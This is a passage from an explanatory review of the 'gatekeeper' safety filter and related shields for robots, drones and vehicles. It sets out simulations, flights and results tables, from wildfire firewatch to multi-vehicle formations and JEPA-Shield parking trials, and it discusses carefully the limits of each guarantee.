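The first simulation maps the inactive sets for a point moving past a round obstacle. The planner follows a line on one side of the obstacle, and the backup manoeuvre leads to a line on the other side. Many states are safe if the point passes the obstacle first and crosses over later, but not if it crosses immediately. gatekeeper's inactive set is visibly larger than those of the other two filters.

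In the second, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s must travel down a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s. The only shelter is a pocket in the side wall, and the backup manoeuvre is to drive there. With a backup CBF or MPS, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it sheltered during the first pass, then left and got through.

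The third simulation uses a detailed model of a car on a five-lane road. The car's own lane is clear. The backup manoeuvre is to change to an empty lane farther over, across a lane with a moving obstacle in it. The car reached the goal with all three filters, but the other two made it change lanes unnecessarily, while gatekeeper kept it going straight.

| Method | Hallway: planner's command unchanged | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: computation time | Road: planner's command unchanged | Road: computation time |
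|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| MPS | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| gatekeeper, parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

The parallel version simulates all switching times at once and makes the same decisions. The hallway and road figures are averages over only five trials each, in scenarios that suit a late switch, and they come from Panagou's own group. The planners were conventional controllers, not learned ones. The simulations show how the objection arises and how searching over switching times can answer it, but not how often this matters in ordinary driving.

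### What still depends on the horizon

The search only partly resolves the objection. gatekeeper still needs a working backup manoeuvre, although the manoeuvre can now begin at any time within the horizon. In the lane example, the robot needs a horizon of at least 1.5 s. With a horizon of 1 s, the only valid option is to brake immediately, so gatekeeper stops at the kerb just as MPS does. A coarse search can fail in the same way. If the far side has only 0.4 m of standing room, a switch beyond the lane is valid only between 1.5 and 1.7 s, and a search in steps of 1 s misses that interval.

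A longer horizon or a finer search requires more computation, which parallel simulation can partly offset. A longer horizon also requires assurance that the robot's path will stay clear for longer. Neither change helps if the backup manoeuvre is poor, because all three filters can certify only states from which that manoeuvre works.

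## What simulations and flights of gatekeeper have shown

### A helicopter at the edge of a wildfire

Human pilots often fly firewatch missions, in which a helicopter follows the edge of a wildfire and its recorded track becomes a map for the firefighters. In the 2022 version of the gatekeeper paper, Agrawal and colleagues simulated an autonomous helicopter on a 50-minute firewatch mission. Its planner targeted a speed of 15 m/s and a distance of 100 m outside the fire.

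The fire began with a perimeter of 16 km and spread at speeds that varied by location. The controllers were not given these speeds, only a maximum of 8 km/h and, every ten seconds, a thermal image of the fire front within 1 km. The backup manoeuvre was to fly directly away from the fire, which the helicopter can do at almost seven times the fire's maximum speed.

A fire spreading at 8 km/h covers 100 m in 45 s, so gatekeeper could approve at most the first 45 s of a plan running alongside a straight front, even though the planner planned 120 s ahead. Each new image let gatekeeper extend the approved part.

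Agrawal and colleagues compared gatekeeper with the unfiltered planner and two existing methods, which they adapted to a spreading fire. One, FASTER, plans trajectories that stay inside the area known to be safe. The other, a backup filter, continuously blends the planner's command with the backup command.

| Method | Closest approach to the fire | Mean distance | Mean speed | Median computation time |
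|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 m inside it | 98 m | 15.1 m/s | 27.3 ms |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s | 78.5 ms |
| Backup filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s | 0.9 ms |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s | 3.4 ms |

The unfiltered planner entered the fire three times. FASTER stayed outside the fire but flew into a pocket in the front, where the fire surrounded it, because its plans did not guarantee safety beyond their horizon. gatekeeper did not enter the pocket because it could not guarantee a way out. The backup filter kept pushing the helicopter off course because the planned path followed the front and the backup manoeuvre led away from it.

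The 3.4 ms computation time covers only gatekeeper's own check, and the planner that feeds it takes another 27.3 ms. FASTER plans and checks in one step, so the fair comparison is about 31 ms for gatekeeper with its planner against 78.5 ms for FASTER. The backup filter is quicker per call than gatekeeper, but it runs 20 times as often and so uses about five times as much computation time overall.

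The simulated fire stayed within the 8 km/h limit and the thermal images were accurate, so the theorem already implies that gatekeeper stays out of the fire. The more informative result is that gatekeeper avoided the fire at almost the planner's own speed, although the comparison covers only one fire.

### Real flights and wrong maps

For the 2024 version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues also flew a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, among obstacles that it had to detect in flight. A real flight includes sensor noise, delays and air currents that a simulation may leave out. The flights show that the method works on a real vehicle, but they cannot establish how often it would fail. Even 100 flights without a collision would leave a failure rate of 3% statistically plausible.

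Real sensors can also violate the assumption that whatever the map shows as safe is safe, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Suppose the earlier robot, which drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², has a map that shows 10 clear metres ahead, but there is a glass door at 9 m. If the sensors detect the door while the robot is still at least 2 m away, gatekeeper can commit to a new trajectory that stops in time.

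If the robot detects the door only from 1.5 m away, no candidate is valid. gatekeeper then keeps the last committed trajectory, so the robot drives another half metre before braking and hits the door at 1.4 m/s. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to 1 m/s. Keeping that trajectory is the right rule when the map is correct, but here it makes the collision worse. A designer could add an emergency stop for such cases, but the proof would not cover it.

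Maps built from camera images gradually become less accurate. A robot without an external positioning system estimates its position by adding up its movements from one image to the next, and small errors accumulate, which engineers call odometry drift. If the drift is 1% of the distance travelled, a wall that the robot mapped 20 m ago may be 20 cm from where the map shows it. The robust version of gatekeeper allows for a position error of fixed size, but drift grows as the robot travels.

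Agrawal, Panagou and colleagues addressed this problem in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (2025). Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, including Panagou, cite that work in *JEPA-Shield* (2026) when they warn that errors in perception and scene reconstruction can make safety checks unreliable. Any certificate of this kind needs a trustworthy limit on how fast the drift can grow, so it replaces an assumption about the map with one about the sensors, which an engineer may find easier to test.

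### Several vehicles

When vehicles fly together, the leader's path can serve as a backup for the others. Agrawal and Panagou tried this in a simulation of three vehicles flying in formation among 24 engagement zones, areas where a weapon could hit them. Each zone's boundary depends on the vehicle's state, which makes the constraints hard to handle with formulas. A planner computes a safe path for the leader in advance. Each follower tries to hold its place beside the leader, and its backup manoeuvre is to take a short safe route to the leader's path and follow it. The followers need to know the leader's path but nothing about each other, because the simulation ignores collisions between vehicles.

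gatekeeper was the only method that kept all three vehicles out of the zones. It needed 3.61 s of computation for the whole flight, compared with 302.65 s for IPOPT, a general-purpose solver that optimised the trajectories directly. Both deviated from the formation by similar amounts, which Agrawal and Panagou take as a sign that gatekeeper's trajectories were close to optimal. But IPOPT's own trajectories entered some zones, so they are an imperfect yardstick. The times also leave out the leader's path, which took about 13 s to compute. With that included for both, gatekeeper needed about 5% of IPOPT's time instead of 1%.

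A filter based on control barrier functions (CBFs) took 9.49 s and also entered zones. It pushed the leader off a path that was already safe, because the path approached a zone faster than the barrier condition allowed. Agrawal and Panagou note that the functions in this filter may not have been valid CBFs under the vehicles' input limits, so its failure is weak evidence about how a well-designed CBF filter would perform.

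*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) adds collision avoidance between vehicles and is intended for aircraft in cities. The leader's path is again the backup, but a follower may join it only where there is a large enough gap. The required gap allows for bends, since two vehicles can be far apart along a winding path but close in space. Every vehicle must receive the committed trajectories of all the others without delay, and only one may replan at a time. The path can serve as a permanent backup only if it ends somewhere the vehicles can stay.

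In one set of simulations, a leader and two followers moved among 25 cylindrical obstacles in 100 random environments. With gatekeeper, no vehicle collided in any trial, whereas nonlinear MPC avoided collisions in 68% of trials and a CBF filter in 22%. MPC kept the formation better, with a mean error of 4.3 m compared with gatekeeper's 6.3 m. Each follower's assigned place was only 5.8 m from the leader, so with gatekeeper the followers were well out of formation much of the time.

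Vielmetti and colleagues also flew three small quadcopters through a narrow gate. The followers had to fall into single file behind the leader and then spread out again. All five flights succeeded. A computer had calculated the trajectories beforehand, and a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopters' positions. The flights show that real vehicles can follow such trajectories, but they did not test gatekeeper's decisions in flight.

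Sharing every trajectory with every vehicle becomes impractical in a large fleet. Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *R3R*, let each vehicle communicate only with neighbours within radio range. The backup is a loiter circle, which the vehicle can fly round indefinitely. A vehicle checks its candidate against its neighbours' committed trajectories and loiter circles, and every trajectory must stay within a distance R_plan of the point where the vehicle planned it. If vehicles must stay δ apart, the radio range has to be

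R_comm = 3R_plan + δ.

To see why, suppose one vehicle is replanning while another follows an older plan. The first will stay within R_plan of its present position. The second will stay within R_plan of where it made its plan, so it could move from one side of that region to the other, ending up 2R_plan from its present position. If the two are now at least 3R_plan + δ apart, they cannot come closer than δ under these plans, so they do not need to communicate.

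The rule is hard to meet for vehicles with a large turning radius. Even if it starts circling immediately, an aircraft with a turning radius of 100 m gets up to 200 m from its starting point, so it needs a radio range of at least 600 m plus the separation distance. The simulations did not test this case, because their vehicles had a turning radius of only 0.25 and a planning radius of 5.16, in the simulation's units.

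Vielmetti and colleagues ran each scenario five times, with up to 128 vehicles in a city-like environment. No run had a safety violation. Every vehicle reached its goal except in the 128-vehicle scenario, where 3% deadlocked. On average, a replanning step with 32 vehicles took 1.4 ms and involved 4.7 neighbours. The amount of computation depends on how crowded a vehicle's surroundings are, not on fleet size.

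These simulations assumed that communication is instant and that no two neighbours replan at the same moment, and the proof depends on both assumptions. If a message arrives late, two vehicles can commit to conflicting trajectories, even though each trajectory looked safe when its vehicle checked it. Vielmetti and colleagues leave unreliable networks to future work.

### Shields around diffusion planners and learned models

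Panagou and her co-authors have also combined shields related to gatekeeper with newer planning methods.

A diffusion planner starts with a random trajectory and refines it step by step. A trained neural network usually guides the refinement, but *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that needs no training. At each step, the planner simulates 20,000 variations of the current trajectory and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. The shield, inspired by gatekeeper and model predictive shielding, replaces the unsafe part of each variation with a stop. It also checks the final average, because averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can produce a path straight through it.

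They simulated parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 random starts for each type of vehicle. The hardest vehicles to park were tractors with trailers, which must also avoid jackknifing. In the simpler trailer model, the shielded planner succeeded in every trial. With a penalty for unsafe trajectories instead of the shield, the same planner succeeded in 64% of trials and violated safety in the other 36%. In the other model, where the tractor also needed time to change speed, the shielded planner succeeded in 98% of trials without a violation, compared with 81% for the penalty version. Planning took 0.58 s for the simpler model and 1.63 s for the other. Shielding during the refinement helped the planner find good solutions by keeping it from wasting samples on unsafe trajectories. These trials do not show how well the shield would work with a learned planner.

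JEPA-Shield uses learning mainly for prediction. Its central component is a world model, a neural network trained to predict how a scene will change if the vehicle takes certain actions. Two other networks translate the predictions into the vehicle's motion and identify unsafe areas in the current camera image. A search procedure then proposes manoeuvres, and the shield checks whether the vehicle could still stop safely. gatekeeper's proof allows an unverified planner but requires a trustworthy model of the vehicle, and in JEPA-Shield that model is learned.

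Kim and colleagues use conformal prediction to allow for the model's mistakes. They compared predicted and true motion on 1,000 trajectories kept out of training and recorded the largest scaled error on each. The shield surrounds every predicted motion with a margin based on the 951st smallest of these errors. If a new trajectory statistically resembles the recorded ones, its true motion has at least a 95% probability of staying within the margin.

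This is a much weaker guarantee than gatekeeper's. It covers a single plan for a few seconds, checked every 0.2 s. It assumes the vehicle carries out the plan without replanning, but the real system replans after every step. It also assumes the network has not missed any unsafe area. The search favours manoeuvres with good predicted outcomes, and these may differ from the recorded manoeuvres on which Kim and colleagues measured the errors.

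The system was tested in 288 simulated parking trials, 96 in each of three settings. The table gives the share of trials in which the vehicle parked without a safety violation.

| Method | Car | Tractor with trailer | Car in a photorealistic car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without the error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
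| Vision-language-action model, no shield | 15.6% | 3.1% | – |
| Diffusion Policy, no shield | 9.4% | 0% | 30.2% |

The full system had no safety violations, and its only failures were trials where the vehicle did not park properly. Without the shield, 34.4% of the trailer trials were unsafe. With zero violations in 288 trials, the full system's true violation rate could still be about 1%. The calibration data came from the same simulated settings as the tests, so a real car park with different lighting or surfaces could produce larger errors.

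The last two rows are learned policies, which turn observations directly into driving commands. The vision-language-action model was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained network that Kim and colleagues trained further on parking. It parked the car every time in situations replayed from its training, but 77.1% of the car trials in new situations were unsafe. Such a policy needs a safety filter, but Kim and colleagues ran both policies without one, so their experiment does not show how often a shield would have to intervene or whether the vehicle would still park. The safety theorem is still the only support for running a learned policy behind gatekeeper.
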